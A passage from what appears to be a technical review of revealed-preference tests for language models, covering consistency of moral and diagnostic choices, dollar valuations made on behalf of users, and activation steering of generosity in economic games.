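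The procedure draws 20 rounds from each model, 140 choices in all. It finds the largest group of models whose pooled choices satisfy GARP, sets that group aside, and repeats the search among the rest until every model belongs to a group. Strict GARP would put nearly every model in its own group, so the study cuts budgets to a third, the lowest CCEI among the seven. It repeats the procedure on 500 random draws. The similarity of two models is the share of draws in which they land in the same group.

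Similarities ranged from 24 percent, between GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 1B, to 48 percent, among Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen 1.5 110B. Seror concludes that the models share a moral core with some variation. This is hard to judge without knowing how often two batches of answers from the same model, or two batches of random answers, would be grouped together. Seror also warns against treating the figure for a single pair as the distance between two agents, because it depends on the rule for forming groups. Averages over many pairs are more stable.

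Grouping agents can give very different results from comparing them two at a time, as American grocery records show. The purchases of two households were compatible 99 percent of the time, mostly because their budgets gave them little chance to conflict. But when the procedure sorted all 480 households together, a typical pair shared a group only 37 percent of the time, partly because of the grouping rule and partly because one household's choices can link two others into a cycle.

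The method is better suited to comparing one model steered in two ways, because the researcher can create as many "agents" as needed. Suppose a researcher runs the priced survey 20 times with a prompt that stresses honesty and 20 times with one that stresses kindness, counting each run as one agent. The procedure sorts all 40 agents, and the researcher compares the average similarity between runs with the same prompt to the average between runs with different prompts. Shuffling the prompt labels many times shows how large a difference would arise by chance.

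If the prompts make no difference, all these averages will be about equal. If each prompt produces its own coherent ordering, they might be 70 percent within honesty, 65 percent within kindness and 30 percent across. Seror proves that the method can recover two types if the average of their within-type figures exceeds the cross-type figure. A researcher testing coherence should still check each within-type figure separately. With 70 percent within honesty, 25 percent within kindness and 30 percent across, the condition holds because the within-type average is 47.5 percent. Yet the kindness runs agree with one another less than they agree with the honesty runs, which suggests that the kindness prompt made the model erratic.

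Honesty and kindness pull apart mainly on the first statement, so a survey for this purpose would need more questions on which they disagree.

### When the wording or the persona changes

Seror concedes that survey answers may not carry over to advice or actions, and that one neutral prompt can't show whether small changes in wording would change the answers. Other researchers have tested moral judgments for this kind of stability, but without prices.

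A model's choices can depend on how many options it is given. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, wrote 1,079 dilemmas with up to six possible actions, each expressing a different moral concern such as care, fairness or authority. Given all six, nearly every model favoured care and fairness. But Llama 3 70B often chose the action based on authority from a longer list and then rejected it when asked about it alone. These choices may still be coherent, because the model may have preferred doing nothing to any of the actions, and the longer list didn't offer that option. The preferences form a cycle only if the model also accepted an action on its own that it had passed over for the one based on authority.

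van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, separated rewording from ordinary noise. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had four models assign blame. Trivial edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, within the 4 to 13 percent that changed when the models saw the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view or in more neutral terms changed 24.3 percent. Changing how the prompt asked for the verdict mattered even more, as two structured versions of the instructions agreed only 67.6 percent of the time.

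The order of the options can change a whole ranking. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse, for every pair among seven kinds. They repeated this at six levels of severity and with the options in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, the model's more likely answers formed a ranking without cycles, which coin flips would produce about once in 400 tries. But reversing the order changed the ranking, or the cycles in it, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity.

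If the questions always present the seven kinds in the same sequence, a model that habitually picks the first option could even produce a perfect ranking, which would reverse if the order were reversed. Averaging over severity and order hides this problem. When Wasson and colleagues did so, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same moral hierarchy, but for three of them the averaged hierarchy didn't match that of any separate set.

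Training can reduce one kind of instability and leave another almost unchanged. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training a model to argue about moral questions lowered how often it changed its verdict when the options swapped places, from 14.3 to 6.6 percent of cases. How often it sided with whoever told the story, even when both parties told it in turn, fell only from 45.3 to 44.0 percent.

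Some changes in judgment are reasonable. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added details that often sway people, such as making the person in danger a relative. These details made most of the 22 models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. Saving a relative is a different outcome from saving a stranger, so a single preference ordering can rank them differently. A stability test should therefore vary only details that should not affect the ordering.

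Of these changes, personas are the closest to steering. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models play 100 characters and rate 30 moral questions from 0 to 5, ten times each. When the same character answered again, ratings had a typical standard deviation of 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.3 for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4. Average ratings varied more between characters, with a typical standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points, depending on the model.

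The personas changed the models' stated values much more than repetition did. However, the repeats used identical wording at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps variation low. The personas could also rate every concern as highly as they liked, so even perfectly steady ratings don't show which concerns they would give up for others. Giving each persona the same questions with priced answers would test those trade-offs.

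## Diagnostic decisions by models told what each error costs

When researchers prompt a model to be generous or honest without specifying how much, it is hard to say exactly how well the model complied. They can set a precise target by specifying how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for medical diagnosis, where missing an illness and wrongly diagnosing one are rarely equally bad. They then inferred from the models' choices how much weight the models gave each kind of mistake.

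Diagnostic decisions are ambiguous in a way that budget choices aren't. A doctor who sends a patient home may think that illness is unlikely or that missing it would do little harm. The researchers therefore had to ask the models how likely illness was as well as what they would do.

### Recovering costs from choices

For each patient description, the researchers asked a model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model answered that it couldn't decide, they counted this as deferring. Otherwise they recorded its decision to diagnose the condition or rule it out.

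They assumed that a false positive (diagnosing an illness the patient doesn't have) costs c_FP, a false negative (ruling out one the patient does have) costs c_FN, and deferring costs c_D either way. If the probability of illness is p, the expected costs are

- (1 − p) c_FP for diagnosing,
- p c_FN for ruling out,
- c_D for deferring.

Suppose a false positive costs 1, a false negative 5 and deferring 0.5. If the probability of disease is 0.20, diagnosing it costs 0.8 on average and ruling it out costs 1, so a model that minimizes expected cost defers.

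Real choices are noisier than that, so Yamin and colleagues used a logit model, a standard tool in economics. It makes each action more likely the lower its expected cost L:

Pr(a) = exp(−Lₐ) / Σ_b exp(−L_b).

In the example, this gives a 43 percent chance of deferring. If all three costs were ten times larger, the chance would be 95 percent. The overall size of the costs thus reflects how reliably a model picks the lowest-cost action, and only their ratios describe its priorities. A computer finds the costs that make the observed choices most likely. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) earlier studied the same kind of problem with only two actions, where a single ratio describes the preferences.

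The cases covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from patient records and a health survey, and the fever and colic cases came from probability models that clinicians had specified. The four language models, all since superseded, were GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

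### How well one set of costs describes the choices

The table shows how often a model chose the action with the lowest expected cost. The first column of figures uses costs the model stated for the condition in general. The other columns use costs fitted to the model's choices under each prompt.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Baseline prompt | Prompt with costs | Prompt with model's own probability |
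|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 82.2% | 77.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 74.6% | 77.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 73.7% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs describe most choices, but the researchers tested them on the same choices used for fitting, which usually overstates a formula's accuracy. The effect is probably small here because the formula has only three adjustable numbers and each combination of model and condition had about 200 cases.

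A more serious problem is that a model can score well by doing the same thing every time. GPT-5 Minimal's baseline choices about diabetes matched its fitted costs in 98.6 percent of cases and its stated costs in none. This is probably because it almost always deferred, while its stated costs implied that it should always decide. Yamin and colleagues report that several baseline policies behaved this way, with a fitted cost of deferring close to zero. Even a model that deferred on 70 percent of patients and chose at random for the rest would score about 70 percent if its fitted costs implied always deferring. Reporting how often each model took its most common action would make the scores easier to interpret.

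The low scores for stated costs don't show that the models misreported their priorities, because the prompt asked what the costs "should be" in a clinical support system, not what costs the model acts on. It also described deferring as sending the patient for further testing, whereas the baseline decision prompt only asked whether the model could decide.

Giving each model its own probability estimate raised every score, and GPT-5 High then matched its fitted costs in every case. Perhaps the models had stable priorities but judged the probability differently each time. They may also have applied a simple cutoff to the number they were given, which is easier than weighing symptoms.

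The sample answers in the prompts also complicate these comparisons. Each prompt included one to show the format, and it read "Can decide: No" in the baseline prompt but "Can decide: Yes" in the prompts with costs or probabilities. Yamin and colleagues found that models acted as if deferring were more costly when the prompt included a probability, and the changed sample may explain part of that.

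### How far stated costs moved the choices

To measure steering, Yamin and colleagues stated a set of costs in the prompt, fitted new costs to the resulting choices and compared the ratios on a scale where each doubling counts equally. If a model's baseline choices imply that a false negative is twice as bad as a false positive, and the prompt sets the ratio at eight, a fitted ratio of four is halfway to the target. They counted a result as on target if it covered 80 to 120 percent of the distance, which in this example means a ratio between about 6.1 and 10.6.

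The ratios usually moved toward the target, but unevenly. They moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings for GPT-5 High and 25 percent for GPT-5 Minimal, and DeepSeek-R1 did worst. GPT-5 High was most often on target, GPT-5 Minimal most often fell short, and Llama most often overshot.

Some of the wrong-way results may be trivial. If the baseline ratio is 7.5 and the target is 8, a drop to 7 counts as moving the wrong way by more than the whole distance to the target. Where a model almost always deferred at baseline, nearly any change raises the fitted cost of deferring toward the target. This may be partly why wrong-way movement was rarer for deferring than for false negatives. The changed sample answer would have pushed in the same direction.

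Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the fitted costs could predict how much a prompt would help. For example, a model's baseline decisions about 100 patients might have a total cost of 50, measured by the true diagnoses and the costs in the prompt. If the model kept its stated probabilities but fully adopted the new costs, the total would fall to 30, a predicted gain of 40 percent. If the total after the prompt is actually 40, the realized gain is 20 percent. Across models, conditions and costs, the correlation between predicted and realized gains was 0.56.

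The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers based the prediction on the costs fitted to the model's choices after the prompt. They conclude that gains differed from the prediction mainly because models adopted the stated costs imperfectly, rather than because their choices no longer fit any set of costs. That is plausible, but the 0.91 relies on costs fitted to the same decisions whose results it predicts, so the 0.56 is a better guide to what a researcher could have known in advance. Even the 0.56 may be partly due to models that almost always deferred, because any prompt that assigns a high cost to deferring gives them a large gain, both predicted and realized.

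The same method failed when the prompt supplied the true probability of illness instead of costs. Gains predicted by assuming better probabilities and unchanged costs correlated at −0.26 with realized gains. Refitting the costs to the new choices raised the correlation to 0.75. So a prompt meant to correct only a model's beliefs also changed the priorities implied by its choices, although the sample answer had changed too.

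### Looking for reversals without a formula

A researcher can test these choices for consistency without the logit formula, much as GARP tests budget choices without a formula for utility. As the probability of illness rises, the expected cost of ruling it out rises, the expected cost of diagnosing it falls, and the cost of deferring stays the same. So for any positive costs, ruling out is best at low probabilities and diagnosing is best at high ones. If the cost of deferring is low enough, deferring is best between c_D/c_FN and 1 − c_D/c_FP.

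With costs of 1 for a false positive, 5 for a false negative and 0.5 for deferring, these cutoffs are 0.10 and 0.50. If deferring cost more than 0.83, it would never have the lowest expected cost, and a single cutoff of c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN), or about 0.17, would separate ruling out from diagnosing.

Any two cutoffs between 0 and 1 correspond to some set of positive costs. Leaving aside stated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, choices therefore fit some set of positive costs if and only if they contain no reversals. A reversal occurs when one patient has a lower probability of illness than another but gets an action closer to diagnosis. Suppose a model diagnoses illness in a patient at 0.20 and rules it out in another at 0.40. The first choice makes sense only if a false negative is at least four times as bad as a false positive, and the second only if it is at most one and a half times as bad.

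Consider five patients whom a model judges under one fixed prompt:

| Patient | Stated probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | Rule out |
| B | 0.20 | Defer |
| C | 0.35 | Rule out |
| D | 0.60 | Diagnose |
| E | 0.80 | Defer |

The choices for B and C form a reversal, and so do those for D and E. The two pairs don't overlap, so removing both reversals means dropping at least two choices, and dropping one from each pair is enough. That leaves three of the five, so the Houtman-Maks index, the largest share of choices that are consistent with each other, is 0.60.

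The index doesn't determine the costs. If we keep A, B and D, a false negative must be between 2 and 16 times as bad as a false positive. If we keep A, C and E, it can be at most 0.57 times as bad. The five choices therefore equally support the reading that the model strongly prioritizes catching illness and the reading that it gives more weight to avoiding false alarms. Fitting a logit model would still produce a single set of costs.

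No set of positive costs can match more choices than the largest group without reversals contains, so if the fitted costs are positive, the published scores are lower bounds on the Houtman-Maks index. The logit model is fitted with the costs that make the full set of choices most likely, and other costs may match more of them. Llama's baseline choices may therefore be more consistent than 61 percent suggests.

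A model that always defers has no reversals, so this test can't detect incoherence in it. But the models also gave the decision they would make if they couldn't defer, and a researcher could check those forced answers for reversals. If the forced answers are also all the same, the researcher needs a wider range of patients, or error costs that favor a different answer.

In a companion paper on the same four conditions and models, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a related test that allows for noise. They sorted each model's stated probabilities into five groups, from lowest to highest, and calculated how often the model chose each action in each group. They then checked whether the mix of actions shifted steadily in one direction as the probability rose, without assuming particular error costs. The shift was clearly steady in nine of the 16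 combinations of model and condition. Six more were compatible with a shift that sometimes paused, and in one, Llama on fever, the shift clearly reversed at some point. None of the four models showed a clearly steady shift on diabetes, where some of them may have given nearly the same answer throughout.

This test is easier to pass than the test for reversals. A model might diagnose 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of patients in the five groups and rule out illness in the rest. Its diagnosis rate rises steadily, but a single cutoff would match only about 74 percent of its choices. A model can therefore pass this test even if its choices fit one set of costs no better than most of the baseline choices did.

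### Newer models deciding on emergency care

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) removed the option of deferring in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They gave newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1,248 patient descriptions and asked whether each patient should go to an emergency department. Some prompts stated how bad a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary visit, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. At 10:1, a model should send anyone whose probability of needing emergency care is at least 1/11.

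A single cutoff generally explained 80 to 100 percent of a model's decisions under a given prompt. The highest figures may again come from models giving almost every case the same answer, because almost everyone should go at 100:1 and almost no one should at 1:100.

The models differed much more in how closely their cutoffs followed the prompt. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering tracked the stated ratios closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. The Claude models' cutoffs moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. The cutoffs of GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models without reasoning barely moved. Claude's decisions were thus fairly coherent under each prompt but did not fully follow it. The results were similar when the prompt stated the cutoff itself, so difficulty converting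 costs into a cutoff is unlikely to be the main reason some models fell short.

### When the stated probability is part of the problem

All these tests treat the model's stated probability as its belief. If the model based a decision on a different belief, a sensible choice can look like a reversal. In the five-patient example, the model may have responded to a reassuring detail about patient C that its stated probability of 0.35 didn't reflect.

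*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* provides evidence that a model's stated probability can leave out some of what it knows about a patient's illness. If the probability included everything the model knows, also knowing its decision would not help predict whether the patient is ill. For example, among patients it rates at 30 percent, those it diagnoses should turn out to be ill no more often than those it rules out. All 16 combinations of model and condition failed this test. Adding Llama's decisions to its stated probabilities reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15 percent. For the other three models the reduction was 5 or 6 percent, so their stated probabilities left out less.

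In the cost-fitting study, Yamin and colleagues tested how much errors in the probabilities would affect their results. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 percent on average changed the typical fitted baseline ratio by no more than 2.5 percent. But this test covers only random errors. If a model consistently overstates risk, its fitted costs will also be wrong, and averaging repeated answers won't correct them.

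The stakes can also change the probabilities a model reports. When the researchers included the costs in the question about probability, Llama's answers typically moved by 0.22, compared with 0.10 when they asked the original question again. A patient's chance of being ill doesn't depend on the cost of a mistake, so a model with stable beliefs would have given the same answer.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) separated this failure from mistakes in applying the costs. The researchers gave six small open models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, two possible actions and stated the cost of each error. The models reported a probability and a decision in the same answer. The stated costs and the reported probability determined which action was right, so the researchers didn't have to fit anything.

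When asked for a short answer without reasoning, the models contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of decisions. For three of the larger models, the rate fell to between 5 and 8 percent when they reasoned first. The error rate measures how closely a model follows the stated costs, so a model that always applied the same wrong cutoff would make these errors even though its choices were coherent.

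Mentioning the payoffs also shifted the short-answer probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random sampling would explain. The researchers then trained the models on examples that paired each model's original probability with the action it implied. This cut the shift to between 0.02 and 0.12 and reduced wrong decisions for every model. But the training carried over poorly to new ways of describing the costs. For example, a model might be trained on questions about bets and insurance, then tested on one about a guaranteed payment. On descriptions unlike any in their training, models trained to give short answers still chose the wrong action 16 to 43 percent of the time.

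## Models judging on behalf of a person whose preferences are described to them

Users steer shopping and travel assistants by describing what they want in a sentence or two, and the model has to judge options as that person would. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's judgments under one such description fit a single utility function. Models valued flights, apartments and hotel rooms in dollars for a described person, then compared priced offers for the same person. None of the six models fully passed, although the test required a utility function of a particular form.

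### Systems that turn a description into a utility function

*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes LISTEN, an earlier system by the same seven researchers for picking one option from a long list. One version, LISTEN-U, scores each option by a weighted sum of attributes such as price and travel time, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The model reads the user's description of their preferences and sets the weights. A program then scores every option and shows the model the winner, and the model criticizes that choice and revises the weights. The experiments repeated this process for 25 rounds.

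Suppose the list runs from a $200 flight that takes eight hours to a $400 flight that takes four. With weights of −0.7 on price and −0.3 on time, the cheap flight wins, scoring −0.3 to the fast flight's −0.7. With weights of −0.4 and −0.6, the fast flight wins. The weights LISTEN-U uses must therefore reflect a stable reading of the description, because if they depend on how the program phrased its request, the recommendation does too.

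Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, use a model to help find good settings for a system, such as the thermal conditions in an office. The user comments on results in plain language, and the model uses the comments to judge which of two results the user would prefer. LILO fits a utility function g to these judgments and uses it to choose the next settings to try. The formula for the fit is

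Pr(y preferred to y′) = Φ((g(y) − g(y′)) / (√2 λ)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and λ measures noise. It treats contradictory judgments as random errors around one stable g. If the contradictions instead come from the way the questions are put, collecting more judgments won't average them out.

LILO found better settings than rival methods, especially in early rounds, though a second language model simulated the user. A system can succeed at this without making coherent judgments throughout, because it only has to find a good option. Ford and colleagues also tested a different kind of question from those used in LISTEN-U and LILO. Their test elicits dollar amounts, while LISTEN-U elicits weights and LILO elicits a preference between two results.

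### What a value in dollars implies

Ford and colleagues asked models two kinds of question. In an item question, the model states the most the user would pay for something. In an offer question, the model sees two items with listed prices and states how much to add to the second price to make the user indifferent between the offers. A negative answer means the second price would have to fall, so the sign shows which offer the model thinks the user prefers.

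To connect the answers, the researchers assume that an offer's utility is the item's value minus its price. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) describes this property as an invariance, meaning that adding the same amount of money to both options never changes their ranking.

Suppose a model values a hotel room with a sea view at $50 and a plain room at $30. It should prefer the sea-view room when that room costs less than $20 more than the plain one, and the plain room when the difference is over $20. If the sea-view room costs $35 and the plain one $10, their utilities (value minus price) are 15 and 20, so the model should answer that the plain room could cost $5 more before the two were equally good. An answer of $15 would be $10 more than the item values imply, and an answer of −$5 would mean the model preferred the sea-view room.

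The dollar amounts given in answers to offer questions should also be additive. If offer B could cost up to $8 more and still be as good as A, and C could cost up to $4 more and still be as good as B, then C should be able to cost up to $12 more and still be as good as A.

### The test and its results

The items were 19 flights, 21 apartments and three hotel rooms. The hotel rooms differed only in star rating. Each prompt included one of three descriptions of the user. For flights, the user mainly wanted a low fare, mainly wanted a short trip, or tried to balance the two. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times, without seeing its earlier answers.

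For each description, the researchers found the item values that came closest to the model's average answers. Every item got its own value, with no formula linking it to star ratings or travel times. They measured the remaining gap as

T = √( (1/Q) Σ (Ȳ_c − m_c)² ),

where Q is the number of questions, Ȳ_c is the average answer to question c, and m_c is the answer that the best-fitting values imply. If a model values the two rooms at $50 and $30 but answers $15 to the offer question, the best-fitting values are $46.67 and $33.33. Each of the three answers then misses by $3.33, so T is $3.33, only a third of the original disagreement.

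Even a coherent model would show some gap because its answers vary randomly. The researchers therefore simulated 2,000 data sets in which the best-fitting values were exactly right and the answers varied as much as the real ones. They rejected coherence if at most 0.56 percent of the simulated gaps were as large as the real one. This cutoff limits the chance of any false rejection in a model's nine tests to 5 percent.

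The table shows how many of the nine tests each model failed and the average gap as a share of listed prices. The last two columns show, for 48 pairs of offers, how often the direct comparison differed significantly from the one implied by the item values, and how often the two methods clearly favored opposite offers.

| Model | Tests failed | Gap, flights | Gap, apartments | Gap, hotels | Methods differed | Opposite offers |
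|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The largest dollar differences between the two methods seldom changed which offer won. For hotels, the methods differed by at least a quarter of the average price in 37 of 72 comparisons across the six models, even allowing for random variation. For flights and apartments, this happened in only 9 of 216. Yet hotels accounted for just one of the 19 cases in which the methods favored opposite offers. The hotel offers ranged from $100 to $1,000 a night and from 0.5 to 5 stars, so one offer was probably often so much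 better that even a large error didn't change the winner. The hotel differences were larger partly because three values were fitted to 23 answers, while 19 flight values were fitted to 38.

Qwen failed the fewest tests, mainly because its answers were noisier. Random variation could easily explain its $67 gap for apartments when the user mainly wanted low rent, but for noise alone to produce that gap in an average of 15 answers, individual answers would need a standard deviation of about $380. Gemini's gap under the same description was only $48, but it failed because its answers varied much less. A designer who chose the model that failed the fewest tests could end up with the most erratic one.

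The test uses average answers, so a model that switches between two sets of item values from run to run would also pass.

Direct comparisons disagreed with the sum of two smaller steps in 6 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the model. In a separate check, the researchers divided only four changes in floor area or travel time into finer steps. The average discrepancy grew from 8 percent of the price with two steps to 36 percent with 16 for GPT-OSS, and from 6 to 17 percent for Claude. Rounding could cause this. If each of 16 small improvements is worth $5 but the model answers $10 every time, the total is $80 too high.

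The gap also depended on the description. GPT-5.5's gap for flights was $8 when the user mainly wanted a low fare and $23 when the user mainly wanted a short trip, and three other models showed the same pattern. A user who cares about little except price values all flights about equally, which leaves less room for contradictions. A steered model can therefore look more coherent just because its assigned value makes the items nearly interchangeable. Every prompt contained a description, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have been more coherent without one.

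### Why a rejection does not rule out an ordering

Quasi-linearity is a stronger requirement than GARP. Lanier and colleagues explain that choices from budgets fit a quasi-linear utility function exactly when no reshuffling of the chosen bundles among the prices would lower their total cost. The festival shopper from an earlier section, who buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), satisfies GARP but fails this condition. If the shopper's utility were quasi-linear, the first purchase would imply that the larger bundle is worth at most $2 more than the smaller one, but the second would imply that it is worth at least $4 more.

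The same can happen with hotel rooms. Suppose a person has $100 and ranks offers by the quality of the room multiplied by the money left over. The sea-view room has a quality of 2, the plain room has a quality of 10/7, and having no room counts as 1. This person would pay at most $50 for the sea-view room, because 2 × 50 equals 1 × 100, and at most $30 for the plain room, because 10/7 × 70 is also 100.

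Now the sea-view room costs $29 and the plain room $2. Subtracting the prices from the item values gives 21 for the sea-view room and 28 for the plain room, which ranks the plain room higher. But this person prefers the sea-view room, which scores 2 × 71 = 142 against 10/7 × 98 = 140. The two methods give opposite rankings even though the person follows a single ordering in which more money is always better. So even the reversals in the table don't prove that a model lacks an ordering.

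Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes effects of wealth and tight budgets. These effects should be small for flights, where the three main reference offers cost $220 to $520. If a person with $10,000 ranked flights by the same kind of formula, a $300 change in price would alter a $100 difference in value by only about $3. The average gaps for flights were $8 to $18, which these effects can't easily explain unless the model assumes a much poorer user. The effects could be larger for rents of up to $3,400 a month and hotel rooms at $1,000 a night. A model might also treat a high price as a sign of quality, in which case the item's value would depend on its listed price.

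Assuming quasi-linear preferences is still a reasonable starting point. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* found support for them in a laboratory experiment on paid work. It found little support for preferences that were also convex, meaning that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes, but Ford and colleagues don't assume convexity.

A researcher could avoid the dollar assumption by setting the prices at the model's stated maximums. The sea-view room at $50 and the plain room at $30 are then each exactly as good as no room, so the two offers must tie under any ordering in which money matters, whether or not it is quasi-linear. Ranking one clearly above the other would be inconsistent with those maximums. Ford and colleagues used fixed prices, so most of their comparisons depend on the assumption.

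### Whether the judgments match the person

The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, so nobody checked the models' answers with the people described. A model that valued every flight as if the user loved long trips could pass all nine tests.

The LISTEN experiments compared a model's choices with a person's. For each task, someone with experience of it described their preferences and ranked 11 to 16 of the options. LISTEN-U did well when a weighted sum suited those preferences, but could do poorly when it didn't. With headphones, for example, its choices improved when the researchers removed strict requirements, such as a budget limit, from the description. A strict limit is a coherent preference, but a weighted sum can't express it, because a good enough battery can always make up for a price above the limit. A poor recommendation may therefore come from the formula rather than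 from the model misunderstanding the user.

When other people read the descriptions and chose on the writer's behalf, many of their top choices weren't among the options the writer had ranked. The sample was tiny, with four people's choices per task, but it suggests that a short description can fit several preference orderings. If so, even a perfectly coherent model would have to guess which one the user meant.

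Describing the user can at least move a model's valuations in the expected direction. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between pairs of hotel rooms for a user, then fitted a logit model to the choices. If a harbour view raises a room's score in the logit model as much as an extra HK$400 lowers it, the view is worth HK$400 to the language model. The language models' valuations were generally higher than those of human guests in an earlier study. They rose when the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, and fell when the user was a student on a budget. Several smaller models gave unusable results, such as always choosing the first room or apparently preferring higher prices.

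Ford and colleagues didn't test any remedies, but they advise designers to repeat the audit on their own items, choose a more consistent model and check its judgments against those of real people. Two studies of other systems suggest further options. Kobalczyk and colleagues got more reliable utility estimates by asking a model to pick the better of two results than by asking it for scores from 0 to 1. *Aligning with Logic* (2024), cited by Jovine and colleagues, used a method called REPAIR to make models' comparisons more logically consistent, which improved the rankings based on them. Neither study shows that its approach would make dollar valuations agree with direct comparisons of offers.

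It is also unclear how much consistency a designer should demand. The amounts people say they would pay depend on how a question is framed, so users might fail the same tests. Ford and colleagues propose asking people and models the same questions, which would show whether the models' answers are less consistent than those of the people they stand in for.

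## Generosity changed by intervening inside the network

When a prompt asks a model to be generous, the model has to interpret the word. Steering the model's activations avoids this by leaving the prompt unchanged. Several teams have steered models this way in games about giving and greatly changed how much the models gave. But the questions they used could not show whether the answers reflected a single preference ordering.

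### Finding a direction and adding it

As a model reads a text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per fragment. To find a direction for generosity, researchers run the model on a generous text and a matching selfish one, then subtract the second list of numbers from the first. They can then add a multiple of the difference while the model answers a new question:

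h′ = h + αf,

where h is the model's own activation, f is the generosity vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes toward selfishness. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, used vectors of this kind for gender, age and framing in the dictator game. Ma also removed from each vector whatever it shared with the others, so that changing one variable would not change another by accident.

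Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, built a vector for altruism in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model to divide $100 with another player, using two prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away an average of 49.1 percent with "generous" and 22.1 percent with "selfish". With neither word it gave 46.4 percent, so the contrast mostly separates selfish behaviour from the model's ordinary behaviour.

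The raw difference between two activations mixes many signals. To separate them, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept the features that differed in the same direction across nine versions of the prompt pair, then selected the 2,048 with the largest differences. They built the vector from 655 of these, which were relatively more active either on quick judgments or on tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

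Swapping feature values between the two prompts showed that some of these features influence giving. When the model read the generous prompt but the reasoning-related features took their values from the selfish one, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. Swapping an equal number of randomly chosen features from outside the 655 lowered it by 0.6 points.

### One vector in several games

Zhang and colleagues then added the vector under a neutral prompt, in games they had not used to find it. In the trust game, an investor sends part of $100 to another player, who receives three times the amount and may return some of it. The model invested 16.4 percent without steering, 43.2 percent at α = 1 and 2.8 percent at α = −1. Contributions to a common fund also rose and fell with α, as did offers in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing.

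When the model was deciding whether to accept an offer, positive steering raised the lowest offer it would accept. That suggests a concern for equal shares more than generosity, since a generous player would accept a low offer and let the other keep the rest. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) classed accepting an offer as the altruistic choice when they built their own vector in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, so two vectors labelled "altruism" may push the same decision in opposite directions.

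A simpler explanation is that Zhang and colleagues' vector changes which numbers the model tends to write. Their prompts always asked for the amount that went to the other player, or for the smallest acceptable offer, so a larger number always counted as the generous or fair answer. Some of the selected features directly promote words such as "zero", "split" and "50". The researchers found that steering barely changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, but puzzles have correct answers, which may make the model's responses harder to shift. Asking how much the model keeps would be a more direct check, because a more generous model should give a smaller number.

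### Stated reasons and actual choices

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, let the model explain its answers. They derived an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from its responses to 50 moral dilemmas under instructions that encouraged either altruism or self-interest. In the dictator game, the model gave $15 of $100 without steering and up to $55 at a steering strength of 3.

Its reasons changed as well. The table shows how often certain words appeared per response at three steering strengths.

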